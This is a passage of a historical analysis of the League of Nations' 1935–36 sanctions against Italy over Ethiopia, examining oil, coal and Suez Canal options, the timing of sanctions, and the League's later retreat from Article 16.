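| Normal | 292,000 | 2.4–2.7 months |
| Half of normal | 158,000 | 4.4–5.1 months |
| A quarter of normal | 92,000 | 7.6–8.7 months |
| None | 25,000 | 28–32 months |

Addis Ababa fell on 5 May 1936, and Italy could have lasted until the middle of that month without importing any oil if it had halved all other consumption.

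Halving consumption would have been painful but not impossible for a dictatorship at war. According to a census of 1937–38, transport used about two-thirds of the fuel oil and other heavy fuels that Italian industry consumed, and three-quarters of its petrol. Some of that transport served the war, because ships had to carry the army's supplies to East Africa. The navy also needed a reserve in case Britain attacked. The total also combined products that could not replace one another, so Italy might have run short of petrol or lubricants while it still had plenty of fuel oil. The experts thought that substitutes such as alcohol could save about 100,000 tonnes of petrol a year, but that Italy could replace very little of its fuel oil.

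The estimates were uncertain. Four days before the experts reported, Gilbert told Washington that they were working with much lower figures of 500,000 tonnes in store and 2 to 2.5 million needed each year. These would have given the army 17 to 25 months of fuel and the whole country two and a half to three months, so the conclusion hardly changes. The experts also suspected that Italy had bought a large amount of oil that was still in Romania, where an embargo could have trapped it. Their Mexican chairman complained to Gilbert that British officials had urged him to support an embargo and were now citing the figures as proof that it was impractical.

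Italy replied that the report's experts had greatly exaggerated how much oil the army was using, according to the *Daily Mail*'s correspondent in Rome. It said existing stocks would supply the army, navy and air force until the end of the campaign (Papers Past). This was propaganda, but on the experts' own figures it was probably true. Walters was right that the Italian army depended on oil, but an embargo would have stopped Italy's imports without cutting off the army, which would have been the last to run short.

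### Ristuccia's test of a coal embargo

Even if an embargo could not have starved the army of fuel, it might have done enough damage at home to make Mussolini stop. Ristuccia examines this possibility by imagining that the League had added coal and crude oil to its sanctions on 18 November 1935 and kept both embargoes in force until 4 July 1936. In his scenario, every country except Germany and the United States takes part, Germany sells Italy no more coal than it actually did, and the United States sells it no more oil than in peacetime. These assumptions are generous to the League, because in reality several members refused to take part and American oil exports rose sharply.

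Ristuccia began with Italy's coal supply in 1935, subtracted what the state railways had added to their stocks, and raised the result by 5 per cent to allow for growth. He then worked out how much of the yearly demand fell between November and June, when people heated their homes.

| November 1935 to June 1936 | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Demand from industry and transport | 6.4 |
| Demand for heating and other uses | 4.7 |
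| **Total demand** | **11.0** |
| Railway stocks | 2.9 |
| Italian mines | 1.0 |
| Imports from Germany | 4.7 |
| **Total supply** | **8.6** |
| **Shortfall** | **2.4** |

(The first two figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The shortfall is 22 per cent of demand. If every factory had lost that share of its coal and cut output to match, the result would have been what Ristuccia calls economic collapse. But the available coal was more than industry needed, so the government could have made households bear most of the loss. Giving industry all the coal it needed would have cut other uses by 53 per cent, which he considers too much even for a dictatorship. He thinks they could have been cut by one-third, which would have reduced the shortfall to 0.9 million tonnes. Slowing down textiles, construction, glass and building materials by 15 per cent would have saved another 0.3 million.

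The remaining gap is small, and Ristuccia probably overstates it. He counts only the railways' stocks, but Guarneri recalled that industrial firms had enough fuel and metals for about six months. Mussolini had also halted new building in August 1935 to save imported materials, and construction was more than 40 per cent lower in 1936 than in 1935. Germany could probably have sold more coal as well. It supplied 813,000 tonnes in November 1935 but 402,000 the following June. If it had kept up the November rate, Italy would have received an extra 1.8 million tonnes by the end of June, twice the shortfall left after the cut in heating.

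Ristuccia concludes that Italy could have managed without League coal until about November 1936. His figures for each industry's coal use come from the 1937–38 census, so they are only approximate for the winter of the sanctions. But so many of his other assumptions favour the League that his conclusion is convincing, as long as Germany kept selling coal. Losing League coal would have left Italians colder but would not have stopped the war.

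### Crude oil and the meaning of "peacetime"

Ristuccia used monthly data from 1930 to 1935 to estimate how much crude oil Italy imported for each unit of industrial output. The estimate depended mainly on the price of oil compared with wages, the price of other imports, the amount of industrial equipment and the time of year. He then calculated how much crude Italy would have needed during the sanctions. He assumed that stocks would cover the first months, so industry would feel the embargo only from March 1936.

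| Crude oil needed (tonnes) | March | April | May | June | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices unchanged | 22,940 | 8,400 | 31,656 | 0 | 15,749 |
| Crude twice as expensive relative to wages | 11,255 | 5,109 | 23,104 | 0 | 9,867 |

The result depends on how much crude the United States would have supplied. Ristuccia first assumes 11,415 tonnes a month. At unchanged prices, this would have covered 72 per cent of average demand, and he reckons that industrial output would have fallen by 28 per cent. But the Italian government controlled oil imports and could influence wages. It could have pushed firms to use less crude by doubling its relative price, and output would then have stayed almost normal, with a small dip in May.

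His other figure for American supply is about 2,000 tonnes a month, and with it he finds that output would have fallen by 80 per cent in March.

Both figures could pass for a "peacetime" level of American exports. The lower one is the monthly average from January 1930 to October 1935. The higher one is the largest monthly shipment, in August 1934, and the United States sent Italy no other crude in the year to June 1935. An average is the more natural meaning of "normal", but the American government had not defined the term, and an oil company could have pointed to August 1934. Ristuccia concludes that the formula was too elastic for the League to rely on, and that the League would have failed if it had acted alone.

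His exact numbers are less reliable than this conclusion. The model predicts that Italy would have needed no crude in June 1936, which cannot be right for a working economy, and that its needs would have nearly quadrupled between April and May. It also assumes that a shortage of crude would have reduced all industrial output by the same proportion. Italian factories ran largely on coal and electricity, and dams produced about 92 per cent of the electricity, so it is hard to believe that losing several thousand tonnes of crude a month would have shut down four-fifths of Italian industry.

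### Why the published version is more hopeful

Crude was also only a small part of the oil Italy bought. Italian customs recorded 143,000 tonnes of crude imports in 1934, when Italy bought nearly 3 million tonnes of oil in total. The customs figure leaves out oil that went to refineries in the free ports of Fiume and Trieste, but Italy still imported far more refined products than crude. Fuel oil alone made up about 70 per cent of its oil purchases. The working paper did not model an embargo on refined products.

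Ristuccia's published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), covers them and concludes instead that Italy was vulnerable to an embargo that included fuel oil and residuals, the heavy oil left over from refining. Italian plants used residuals as their main raw material for cracking, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. On this account, the League could have succeeded if the United States had merely kept its exports of each product at peacetime levels.

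The trade figures in the working paper help to explain the change. Between July 1934 and June 1935, the United States never supplied more than 19 per cent of Italy's fuel oil in any month, or more than 9 per cent of its residual oil. League members and their colonies supplied most of the rest. If they had stopped selling and American firms had sold only their usual amounts, Italy would have lost most of its supply. There was also less room to argue about what amount was usual, because American sales were low even in their best month. The exception was lubricants, of which the United States supplied between 59 and 90 per cent.

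The two versions therefore disagree less than they seem to. In both, the outcome depends on the United States, but the published version requires much less of it. The League's experts had reached nearly the same conclusion in February 1936.

American firms showed even less restraint. They normally sent Italy about 6,000 tonnes of fuel and residual oil a month, but in February 1936 they shipped roughly 80,000 tonnes of gas oil and fuel oil. Strang, who worked in Italian, British, American and League archives, thinks this trade would have been enough to make an oil embargo ineffective. He points out that the United States produced two-thirds of the world's oil.

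Strang is right about what happened, but American exports that winter do not prove what would have happened under an embargo, because American firms had not yet been in the position of being the only ones breaking one. The member of parliament who wanted the League to move first thought doing so would have shamed Washington into helping. It might have, but the companies would also have been able to charge more, and Roosevelt could not get the law he needed from Congress. An embargo that depended on voluntary restraint by American oil companies would probably have let a lot of oil through.

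Higher oil prices would still have drained Italy's gold, but Ristuccia expects they would have been short-lived, because each new American seller would have pushed them down. The extra cost of hiring tankers for the long voyage from the Gulf of Mexico would have lasted longer.

### Would the shortage have come in time?

The experts expected an oil embargo to take three to three and a half months to become fully effective, even if every country joined it, so the starting date mattered a great deal.

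| Start of a universal embargo | Fully effective | Position in Ethiopia by then |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 1935, with the other sanctions | Late February or early March 1936 | Italy is defeating the northern armies |
| 12 December 1935, when the committee was due to decide | Second half of March | The emperor's last large army is about to fight at Maychew |
| 2 March 1936, when Eden supported an embargo | June | Addis Ababa has fallen |

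The experts based their estimate on Italy's stocks in February, which Italy had been building up, so an embargo in November might have worked a little sooner. Even then, once supplies ran short, the embargo would have had only about two months to force a decision before Addis Ababa fell, and Italy could easily have got through those months by rationing.

Ristuccia's models measure the damage sanctions would have done to Italian industry during the war, but he takes the war's outcome as given. He ends his imagined sanctions when the real ones ended because he accepts that Italy already had enough men and supplies to win, whatever the rest of the world did short of military action. That assumption is reasonable for fuel, but it leaves out how an embargo might have unnerved the Italians.

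An oil embargo would have shaken Italian confidence most around the turn of the year. In late December 1935 the Ethiopians counter-attacked and drove the Italians back from the Takkaze River, and some of their forces nearly reached Eritrea. Some Italian observers called this a "black period", according to TWL Ethiopia. The Italians stopped the advance in January with artillery, bombing and mustard gas. If Mussolini had known in those weeks that his oil imports were about to stop, he might have doubted that he could finish the war before his reserves ran out. On 29 February Eden told the dominion high commissioners that the British had thought until fairly recently that Italy could not win, but that recent Italian victories had led them to modify or abandon that view (Dulanty).

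### Closing the Suez Canal

Closing the Suez Canal would have directly cut the Italian army's supply route. Bunk puts the force that Italy gathered in East Africa at nearly 390,000 troops and 100,000 supporting personnel, all supplied by ships that came through the canal. Fuel stored in Genoa or Naples would have been useless to them if it could not reach Eritrea. According to TWL Ethiopia, closure would "almost certainly" have halted the invasion. Even Ristuccia, who doubts that any other measure would have stopped the army, thinks this one probably would have.

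Italy had some protection against a cutoff of supplies to its army in East Africa, because by October 1935 it had been landing them there for eight months. Press reports from Suez that month described the Eritrean port of Massawa as a fortress with 15-inch guns, surrounded by "a solid mass of ships", and put the number of Italian aircraft in East Africa at more than 500 (Papers Past), though these reports may have been exaggerated. The army could have lived on its stockpiles for a while, but nobody outside the Italian command knew for how long. It would probably have had to stop advancing fairly soon to save fuel and ammunition.

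Italy could also have sent ships round Africa. *Can Suez Canal Be Closed?* (Manawatu Times, 1935) reported the assumption that Britain could stop these ships at the Straits of Gibraltar. An effective closure of the Suez Canal would therefore have required a blockade of Italian shipping at both ends of the Mediterranean, with Britain ready to fire on ships that refused to turn back.

Military historians generally think that Britain would have won if closing the Suez Canal had led to war with Italy. Defence-in-Depth's *Italian influences on British imperial defence grand strategy 1935 43* (2017) reports that most people considered the Italian navy inferior to Britain's. British planners wanted overwhelming naval strength in the Mediterranean to deter an attack, or to win quickly and with few losses if one came. Yet they kept most of the Home Fleet at Portland, in southern England, because they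 worried that sending too many ships might start a war. *British Naval Policy in the Mediterranean 1935-1939* adds that Italy had a long undefended coastline and would have faced total economic collapse in a war with Britain. Britain could therefore have kept the canal closed, at the risk of losing ships it wanted to use against Germany and Japan.

Closing the Suez Canal would also have achieved less with each month that passed. In late April 1936 the Earl of Lytton, who had led the Manchurian inquiry, announced that the League of Nations Union would urge the government to close it. An Italian senator replied in a Rome newspaper that Italy would answer "warlike acts" in kind, according to Papers Past's *The Suez Canal*. By then Italian troops were about a week from Addis Ababa. Closing the canal could still have made the occupation very difficult, but it could no longer have prevented the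 conquest.

### Would he have yielded or fought?

Italian diplomats tried hard to suggest that Mussolini would fight. In February 1936 his ambassadors in Paris and London warned of danger if the League imposed oil sanctions, and the ambassador in London added that Italy would not let the League put its armies at risk (Press, *Italy Sounds a Warning*, 1936). Italy gave up nothing by issuing these warnings, and such warnings had worked before, so they are weak evidence of what Mussolini would have done.

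Mussolini probably would not have attacked Britain over an oil embargo, which Italy could have survived for months through rationing. War with the strongest naval power in Europe would have drained Italy's fuel much faster than the embargo, closed the Mediterranean to its tankers and cut off its army in Africa.

Stronger sanctions could still have led Mussolini into a wider war. A government that expects to run out of fuel has a reason to fight while it still has some, and Japan did so in December 1941, about four months after the United States cut off its oil. Mussolini had also tied his reputation to the war in Ethiopia, and a retreat might have brought him down. Strang believes that strong sanctions could have provoked a wider war, and that no country was willing to risk one for Ethiopia. British leaders wanted above all to avoid such a war, so Mussolini never faced pressure he could not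 ignore, and there is no direct evidence of how he would have responded to it.

If Britain had closed the Suez Canal, Mussolini would have had to choose within weeks between settling and fighting a war he would probably lose. Most of his commanders would have preferred to settle, judging by Badoglio's earlier warning about a war with Britain. But the British cabinet would have had to risk its fleet without knowing whether Mussolini would settle.

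An oil embargo in December 1935 would have been more likely to lead to a bargain. Britain and France had proposed the Hoare–Laval terms, the Ethiopians were about to counter-attack, and Mussolini had not rejected the plan when it collapsed. He might well have accepted it under the threat of losing his oil. The war would then have stopped, and Italy would have kept a large part of Ethiopia.

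## Slow sanctions against quick conquest

Sanctions can prevent a conquest only if they hurt before the conquest is complete. Other governments have to detect the attack and agree on a response, and the aggressor then has to lose enough to change its plans. As an inequality:

time to detect + time to decide + time to hurt < time the aggressor needs

If sanctions take longer to work than the aggressor needs to reach its goal, it will already have what it wanted, whether that is a province or a trained AI system, and sanctions can at best pressure it into giving something back. Sanctions that take effect in time may still fail, because a government may suffer badly and carry on.

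| Days after the attack | Manchuria | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Official account of the facts | 380 | 4 |
| Finding against the attacker | 525 | 4 |
| Sanctions in force | Never | 46 |
| Last major city or capital taken | About 140 | 215 |
| Sanctions exhaust the attacker's foreign currency | – | About 410, on Strang's estimate |

The League lost most of its time over Manchuria establishing the facts and deciding what they meant. If members had instead declared a breach on 24 October 1931, when Japan refused a deadline for withdrawal, and had then prepared sanctions as fast as they did in 1935, the measures would have begun on 5 December, two months before Harbin fell. Only sanctions that hurt Japan very quickly could have worked in that time.

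League members decided quickly to sanction Italy over Ethiopia but chose measures that worked slowly. Italy's preparations were obvious, so members could have started earlier. In an article that Bunk reprints, Nicholas Mulder argues that a serious threat during the build-up would have included an embargo on trade and finance and the closure of the Suez Canal. If the import boycott had begun on 17 March 1935, when Ethiopia complained to the League about the build-up, it would have had 415 days to work before Addis Ababa fell, instead of 169. But Italy had more gold in March than in November, and the Covenant's economic penalty applied only once a member had gone to war.

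### How Italy won in seven months

League governments expected the war to last more than a year, according to Ristuccia. The opening weeks seemed to support this expectation. General Emilio De Bono crossed the border from Eritrea on 3 October and took Adowa within three days, but he stopped after reaching Aksum on 15 October. The roads on the Ethiopian side were little more than tracks, and he wanted to build better ones before advancing. He moved again in November, took Mekelle on the 8th, and stopped again. When Mussolini ordered another advance, De Bono objected that his supply lines could not support it. Mussolini replaced him with Marshal Pietro Badoglio on 14 November.

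The change of commander did not speed up the invasion at first. The Ethiopians had needed until December to gather their armies, because many of the men had to walk hundreds of kilometres to the front. On 15 December they attacked across the Takkaze River and drove the Italians back towards Aksum. On 27 December the Italians had to give up the town of Abiy Addi. Badoglio did not begin his main offensive until February, nearly three months after taking over.

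By then he had more troops and was using poison gas, which a 1925 treaty banned. Italian aircraft dropped more than 200 tonnes of it on northern Ethiopia between 22 December and 18 January, much of it around the Takkaze, where it poisoned soldiers and civilians who drank the water. Ethiopia could do little about the bombing because it had started the war with 13 aircraft and four pilots, against several hundred Italian aircraft.

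In February and early March Badoglio defeated the northern armies at Amba Aradam, in Tembien and in Shire. He beat the emperor's own army at Maychew on 31 March. Haile Selassie had ordered his commanders to fight as guerrillas, but most thought this dishonourable and preferred open battle, where Italian artillery and aircraft did the most damage. A guerrilla war might have lasted past the summer rains and given the sanctions many more months to work.

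Other governments could also have slowed the conquest by helping Ethiopia. Mulder thinks economic, financial and defensive aid would have been the most effective support, but League members did not provide it. The emperor had about £16,000 to spend on modern aircraft, so even a modest loan would have let him buy noticeably more. But training pilots and delivering weapons would have taken months, so this aid would have needed to start well before October.

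### Gradual or immediate pressure

In the 1930s the major powers officially favoured graduated sanctions, which start mildly and tighten in steps. According to Ristuccia, they reasoned that a limited embargo might be enough to make the aggressor reconsider, and would spare the states imposing it unnecessary losses. Because they expected a long war, they thought they would have time to impose harsher measures if the first ones failed. Graduated sanctions also left room to negotiate, which Hoare and Laval wanted.

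Some ministers feared what harsh sanctions might do to Italy itself. The historian Esmonde Robertson, whom Ristuccia quotes, writes that Hoare and Laval often said Mussolini's fall would lead to chaos and a communist victory. Mulder found the same fear among British and French officials planning sanctions against Germany and Italy between 1933 and 1938. In his reply to reviewers in the Tocqueville 21 forum, he says they often ruled out embargoes on raw materials for industries that employed many people, such as textiles, because mass unemployment might start a revolution. These governments wanted to stop Mussolini's war without bringing him down, so they had reason to avoid the most painful measures.

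The economist Albert Hirschman gave a reason to impose sanctions all at once. When trade stops, a country loses most at the beginning, before it has found other suppliers and moved workers and machines to other uses. Because "harassed statesmen" generally take a short-run view, he wrote, these early losses are also the most likely to change a government's mind. Gradual sanctions spread out the initial shock and may never produce it in full.

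Bruno Frey, another economist, pointed out that delay helps the target adapt and gives firms in the sanctioning countries time to prepare ways round the rules. Each of these countries can also profit by selling the target banned goods at a high price and buying its exports cheaply. Ristuccia, who cites both economists, adds that the temptation to break the sanctions grows over time.

Announcing an embargo in advance gives the target time to stockpile, which delays the shortage. Suppose a country has two months' supply of fuel and can buy an extra half a month's supply in each month before an embargo begins. An immediate embargo causes a shortage after two months. With three months' notice, the country builds its stocks up to three and a half months' supply, so the shortage comes six and a half months after the announcement. Each month of notice delays the shortage by a month and a half. These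 figures are invented, but the League gave Italy this kind of notice over oil in November 1935, and Italy had been stockpiling coal since early 1934.

Italian exports followed roughly the course Hirschman's argument predicts. *The Sanctions Weapon* (Mulder 2022) reports that they fell 47 per cent in the first five months of sanctions and then settled at about two-thirds of their earlier level. Industrial production fell 21.2 per cent between October 1935 and June 1936. The partial recovery in exports may show that Italian firms were finding new customers, though by then many people also expected the sanctions to end soon.

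Sanctions that hurt sooner can take longer to agree on, a political problem that Hirschman and Frey's arguments leave out. About fifty governments agreed to the League's measures within weeks, partly because the measures required fairly little of most of them. A demand for a total embargo in October 1935 might have led to months of argument or a smaller coalition. The best solution is to agree on harsh measures in advance, which the League had tried and failed to do in the 1920s.

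### Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925

A threat can work much faster than an embargo because the target may give way before it loses any trade. Joost van Hamel, the Dutch head of the League's legal section, thought the economic weapon "works better by being kept in store", according to a reviewer in the Tocqueville 21 forum.

According to *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, Lloyd George threatened Yugoslavia over Albania in 1921 by asking the Council to agree on measures under Article 16 if Yugoslavia refused to meet its obligations or delayed, and Yugoslavia withdrew its troops. Early in 1923 the Council's president, René Viviani, warned Lithuania that it too would face Article 16 if it kept breaking its armistice with Poland.

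Greece invaded Bulgaria on 22 October 1925 after a shooting on the border. The Council met in Paris four days later and gave both sides 60 hours to withdraw their troops from each other's territory. Greece withdrew in time and later paid compensation. *Revisiting Interwar Global Economic Governance*, a review that covers Mulder's book, credits the economic weapon with dissuading Theodoros Pangalos, the Greek dictator. The Council acted under Article 11, which carried no penalty, so the threat of sanctions was implicit. Britain, France and Italy all wanted the fighting to stop, and the British navy could easily have blockaded Greece.

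In both cases the government had little to lose by backing down. It gave up a strip of border territory that its troops had held for days or months, and it could tell its people that the League had settled the matter. Mussolini, by contrast, would have had to bring home the largest army a European power had ever sent to Africa.

In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Mulder gives two broader reasons why Italy, Japan and Germany were harder to deter in the 1930s. They were large industrial powers that could supply some of their own needs and develop substitutes for other goods. The Depression also gave them the chance they wanted to challenge the international system. Another reason, which he does not mention, is that Britain and France had agreed about Greece but wanted Italy's help against Germany.

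### Mulder's argument about self-sufficiency and haste

Mulder argues that the threat of sanctions also made large powers more aggressive. The blockade of the First World War had convinced their leaders that a country dependent on imports could starve. They therefore tried to produce more at home, and when this was not enough they looked for territory with the resources they lacked. Conquest brought new sanctions, which made the search for resources more urgent. In a passage that Tooze, in *The Economic Weapon*, quotes, Mulder writes that the search for stronger sanctions and the search for self-sufficiency became "locked in an escalatory spiral". (Tooze, a historian, describes himself as a close friend of Mulder's.)

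Japan is Mulder's clearest example. Western countries gradually cut its supplies from 1939, and by late 1941 its trade had fallen by 20 to 25 per cent in eighteen months. After the United States, Britain and the Netherlands stopped its oil, Japan attacked all three to seize what it needed. According to Mulder, the embargo won the argument in Tokyo for the hardliners. Germany is a partial example, since Hitler launched a four-year plan for rearmament and self-sufficiency in 1936, soon after watching the League impose sanctions on Italy.

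The argument is less convincing about Italy's decision to invade. Jentleson (2022), in *Dr. Bruce Jentleson on Nicholas Mulder's "The Economic Weapon"*, accepts that sanctions can backfire but doubts that Mussolini would otherwise have stayed out of Ethiopia, because he had wanted an empire since he first came to power. Geography supports this doubt, since Ethiopia could not supply the oil and coal Italy needed, and the route there ran through a canal that Britain could close. A government that mainly feared a blockade would hardly have sent several hundred thousand men beyond that canal.

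Italy sought self-sufficiency partly because it feared sanctions. Jentleson cites Mulder's figure that the country came to produce 94 per cent of its own food. But in May 1934 Mussolini told the Italian parliament, "Let us not delude ourselves about autarky", and said that Italy would still have to import liquid fuel. Ristuccia notes that Italy's fuel imports rose in the years after the sanctions, when the regime was trying hardest to do without imports.

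Other pressures also pushed these countries towards self-sufficiency. Mulder himself says private lenders were already avoiding Italy in the spring and summer of 1935, months before the League acted. Liane Hewitt, a historian who reviewed his book for Tocqueville 21, points out that German writers were promoting a self-sufficient bloc in central Europe during the First World War. This is evidence that blockade caused the change, but not that the League did. Mulder claims only that fear of blockade drove the trend "in part", in a passage quoted in the review *Nicholas Mulder, The Economic Weapon*. There are also few cases to test the theory on. Harrison (2023) estimates in *Economic Warfare* that at least 80 per cent of what people think they know about the subject comes from Germany between 1914 and 1945.

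Mulder's point about haste fits the conduct of the Ethiopian war better than its origins. Mussolini dismissed De Bono for slowness four days before the sanctions took effect, and because sanctions worked slowly, he had good reason to finish quickly. But he had been demanding a faster advance since October, and the cost of the war and the coming rains would have worried him anyway.

### After the seizure

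Before an attack, the aggressor has to make the dangerous first move. Once it holds the territory, other states have to take the risk of reversing the conquest or accept the loss, which is the advantage of a fait accompli. The aggressor also has more to lose by complying, since it would be giving up territory it has already fought for.

Dan Altman, a political scientist who has studied this tactic, found that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small seizures have continued, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Before 1945, states often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory, but they now more often take a small area and try to avoid a war over it. Italy's invasion of Abyssinia belongs to the older type. Japan's conquest of Manchuria was very large, but its army took the territory in stages and denied that it was fighting a war, so each stage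 seemed a poor reason for other states to start one.

The record of past sanctions gives little reason to expect them to reverse a conquest. Jentleson cites a large collection of cases from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, in which sanctions succeeded 34 per cent of the time overall and 51 per cent when they sought only modest changes in policy. He thinks sanctions are less likely to succeed when the target cares more about the issue than the states imposing them do, as Italy plainly did about Ethiopia.

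Such figures depend on which cases are counted. A government that expects sanctions to hurt badly may give in when threatened, so the sanctions that states impose fall mostly on targets that have already decided to endure them. The League imposed sanctions to stop an invasion only once, against Italy, and failed. If the threats of sanctions against Yugoslavia and Greece are also counted, it succeeded in two cases out of three.

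This selection effect makes sanctions look weaker than they are, but other effects make them look stronger. Governments often avoid imposing sanctions they expect to fail, as they did over Manchuria, and those cases are not counted either. Some targets that yield would have done so without any economic threat. Greece may have been one of them in 1925, when three great powers all wanted it to withdraw.

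## Lifting the sanctions and the loss of belief in League enforcement

League members had imposed sanctions on Italy to stop its war in Abyssinia. After Addis Ababa fell on 5 May 1936, they had to decide whether to keep the sanctions in the hope of reversing the conquest.

### The British decision

At a Conservative dinner on 10 June, Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, called Lord Cecil's claim that sanctions could still save Ethiopia's independence "the very midsummer of madness". According to Papers Past's *Tried and Failed*, a press report of the speech, he argued that the more effective sanctions became, the more likely they were to cause a war, and that governments would not fight unless their own vital interests were at stake. He wanted to limit the League to tasks within its real powers and to keep the peace through regional arrangements. The next day Baldwin told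 parliament that these were Chamberlain's personal and provisional thoughts, but he did not complain about them.

On 18 June Anthony Eden announced that the government wanted to end the sanctions. He admitted in the debate that they had not achieved their purpose (Hansard, 1936). He said that only outside military action could restore Ethiopia, and that he knew of no government willing to take it. Without a definite purpose, he said, the sanctions would crumble within weeks and leave the League looking even weaker. He also promised that Britain would go on protecting the Mediterranean states that had applied sanctions, in case Italy attacked them afterwards.

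Baldwin had hoped for Labour's agreement. An American diplomatic telegram published by the Office of the Historian reports that Labour's conditions included British support for expelling Italy from the League, and the talks failed. In the debate Arthur Greenwood, for Labour, reminded Eden that he had told the League in April that Britain would consider further sanctions.

David Lloyd George made a more practical case for continuing sanctions. In the Boer War, he said, Britain had captured Pretoria within months, then doubled its forces and spent two more years fighting guerrillas. He argued that Italy would face the same strain in Ethiopia, and that another year of sanctions would let the League negotiate a settlement that restored some independence. The sanctions had cost Britain £7 million in trade, which he said was two-thirds of what the British Empire had spent on a single day of the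 world war. Eden answered that no Ethiopian authority survived even in the unoccupied west, where the local people were hostile to the emperor.

Lloyd George was right that the fighting would continue, since Ethiopian guerrillas harassed the Italians until 1941. Strang estimated that Italy would have run out of foreign currency only about four months after the sanctions ended. But Mussolini had already proclaimed an empire, and the shortage would have had to lead him to give part of it back. The League's members would also have had to stay united much longer than they had expected. The case for waiting until the autumn was reasonable, but a full Italian withdrawal was unlikely.

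### The Assembly meets

Haile Selassie addressed the Assembly on 30 June. Italian journalists whistled and jeered until officials removed them. Speaking in Amharic, he described how groups of Italian aircraft had sprayed poison over soldiers, villagers, cattle and rivers. In the speech, *Appeal to The League of Nations* (Haile Selassie, 1936), he demanded for his people "the assistance promised" eight months earlier, when some fifty governments had condemned the invasion. He warned that every small state depended on the same promises, and asked what answer he should take home.

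According to the Wairarapa Age's *Cessation of Sanctions* (1936), his delegation then submitted one resolution against recognising territorial changes made by force and another requesting a loan of £10 million. The loan could have supported the resistance without committing any member to fight, but the Assembly refused it.

The strongest support for keeping sanctions came from South Africa. Papers Past's *If the League Collapses* reports that the prime minister, J. B. M. Hertzog, said in June that his country had "no right to be unfaithful to the league" because others were. He was defending a promise, though South Africa alone could hardly have hurt Italy. In Geneva the South African delegate, Charles te Water, contrasted Britain's proud lead in September with fifty nations' failure to protect the weakest of them. Delegates "shuffled uncomfortably", according to a correspondent quoted in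 Papers Past's *Air of Dejection*. The Spectator sympathised, but thought the British and French positions, supported by the Soviet Union and Canada, had made the end of sanctions inevitable.

On 4 July the Assembly voted by 44 to one to ask the Co-ordination Committee to propose ending the sanctions. Papers Past's *Assembly Adjourns* reports that Ethiopia voted against, while South Africa, Chile, Panama and Venezuela abstained. Ethiopia could not block the text because the Assembly treated it as a recommendation. The lawyer Nigel White explains in *The League of Nations, autonomy and collective security* that League practice let recommendations pass by a majority. The Assembly's president, Paul van Zeeland of Belgium, said it had come through "the narrowest and darkest passage in its history", according to Papers Past.

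The Co-ordination Committee met two days later and accepted Britain's proposed end date of 15 July over the 10 July suggested by Portugal and Switzerland. Haiti's delegate, whose country had sent Italy 23 per cent of its exports, asked about compensation. Poland's delegate said his country had already stopped applying sanctions, and Salvador de Madariaga of Spain protested against states cancelling a collective agreement on their own. Lloyd George had told parliament on 18 June that no member had withdrawn, so Britain's announcement may have helped start the crumbling that Eden feared. According to Papers Past's *End of Sanctions*, the general opinion in Geneva was that the League would never impose sanctions again unless all nations were also willing to apply military pressure.

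### Members retreat from Article 16

The first retreat came before the Assembly voted. On 1 July 1936 the foreign ministers of Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, most of which had been neutral in the First World War, issued a joint declaration complaining that members had never carried out the Covenant's promise of disarmament. They said that as long as members applied the Covenant incompletely and inconsistently, their governments would take this into account when deciding what Article 16 required of them.

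The Assembly had also invited proposals for improving the Covenant. A committee of 28 members took them up, according to an index published by the League of Nations (1936). New Zealand wanted immediate and automatic economic sanctions, backed by military force. Other governments wanted to weaken or drop coercion, partly so that non-member states might join. Members could agree on only a few changes, mostly formal ones, and Article 16 kept its old wording. A protocol of September 1938 would have separated the Covenant from the peace treaties, but it never came into force.

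Governments changed the meaning of Article 16 by declaration. In May 1938 the League Council accepted that Switzerland would no longer take part in sanctions of any kind. In July the Nordic countries, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg declared that sanctions had become optional for every member. Britain told the Assembly in September that it accepted no automatic duty to apply them. White describes the result as a decision by the Assembly's majority to replace an obligation with an option. The 1921 rules had already let each state judge whether a breach had occurred, and now a state could acknowledge a breach and still decline to apply sanctions.

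Japan's full-scale war on China, which began in July 1937, showed how little belief in League enforcement remained. China appealed to the League in September. The Assembly condemned the bombing of Chinese cities and found that Japan had broken the Nine-Power Treaty and the Pact of Paris. It offered China moral support, asked members not to weaken Chinese resistance, and referred the matter to the parties to the Nine-Power Treaty. They met in Brussels in November. The United States attended and Japan refused to, and the conference agreed on no penalty.

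A year later China tried again under Article 17, which extended the Covenant's procedures to disputes with non-members, which by then included Japan. If a non-member refused the League's invitation and went to war against a member, Article 16 applied. Japan refused, and on 30 September 1938 the Council declared that members could now apply sanctions individually, but it organised no joint action. China had obtained the legal finding it had lacked in 1931–33, but members no longer treated such a finding as requiring them to act.

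The League was harsher with the Soviet Union, which attacked Finland on 30 November 1939. Finland appealed under Article 15. The Assembly condemned the attack on 14 December, and the Council expelled the Soviet Union the same day. According to the notes published by the U.S. State Department, China, Greece and Yugoslavia abstained, and Iran and Peru were absent. The Assembly urged members to help Finland, but they imposed no joint sanctions. Britain and France were already at war with Germany, which had made a pact with the Soviet Union in August, so they had much less reason to protect relations with the Soviet Union than they had with Italy in 1935. Expulsion also required no member to give up any trade. It did not stop the war, which ended in March 1940 with Finland ceding territory.

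### Did the failure embolden Hitler and Japan?

Critics of the British decision predicted that it would encourage further attacks. In the censure debate, recorded in Hansard's *Foreign Policy*, Clement Attlee said that small states would stop trusting collective security and "make their peace with the various aggressors".

Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in March 1936, two months before Addis Ababa fell and while the sanctions were still in force, so the lifting of the sanctions cannot have prompted that move. He could have drawn conclusions about League enforcement from the Hoare–Laval plan and the delays over oil sanctions. He also had a more concrete reason for confidence, because the Ethiopian crisis had divided Italy from Britain and France, and Mussolini had indicated that he would not act.

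Political scientists disagree about whether governments judge one another's resolve by past conduct. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), studied crises before the First World War and argued that people explain unwelcome behaviour by character and welcome behaviour by circumstances. A government therefore tends to put an enemy's retreat down to circumstances and does not count on another, but to see an ally's retreat as proof of weakness. If Mercer is right, the end of sanctions should have damaged the League's reputation more among its supporters than in Berlin.

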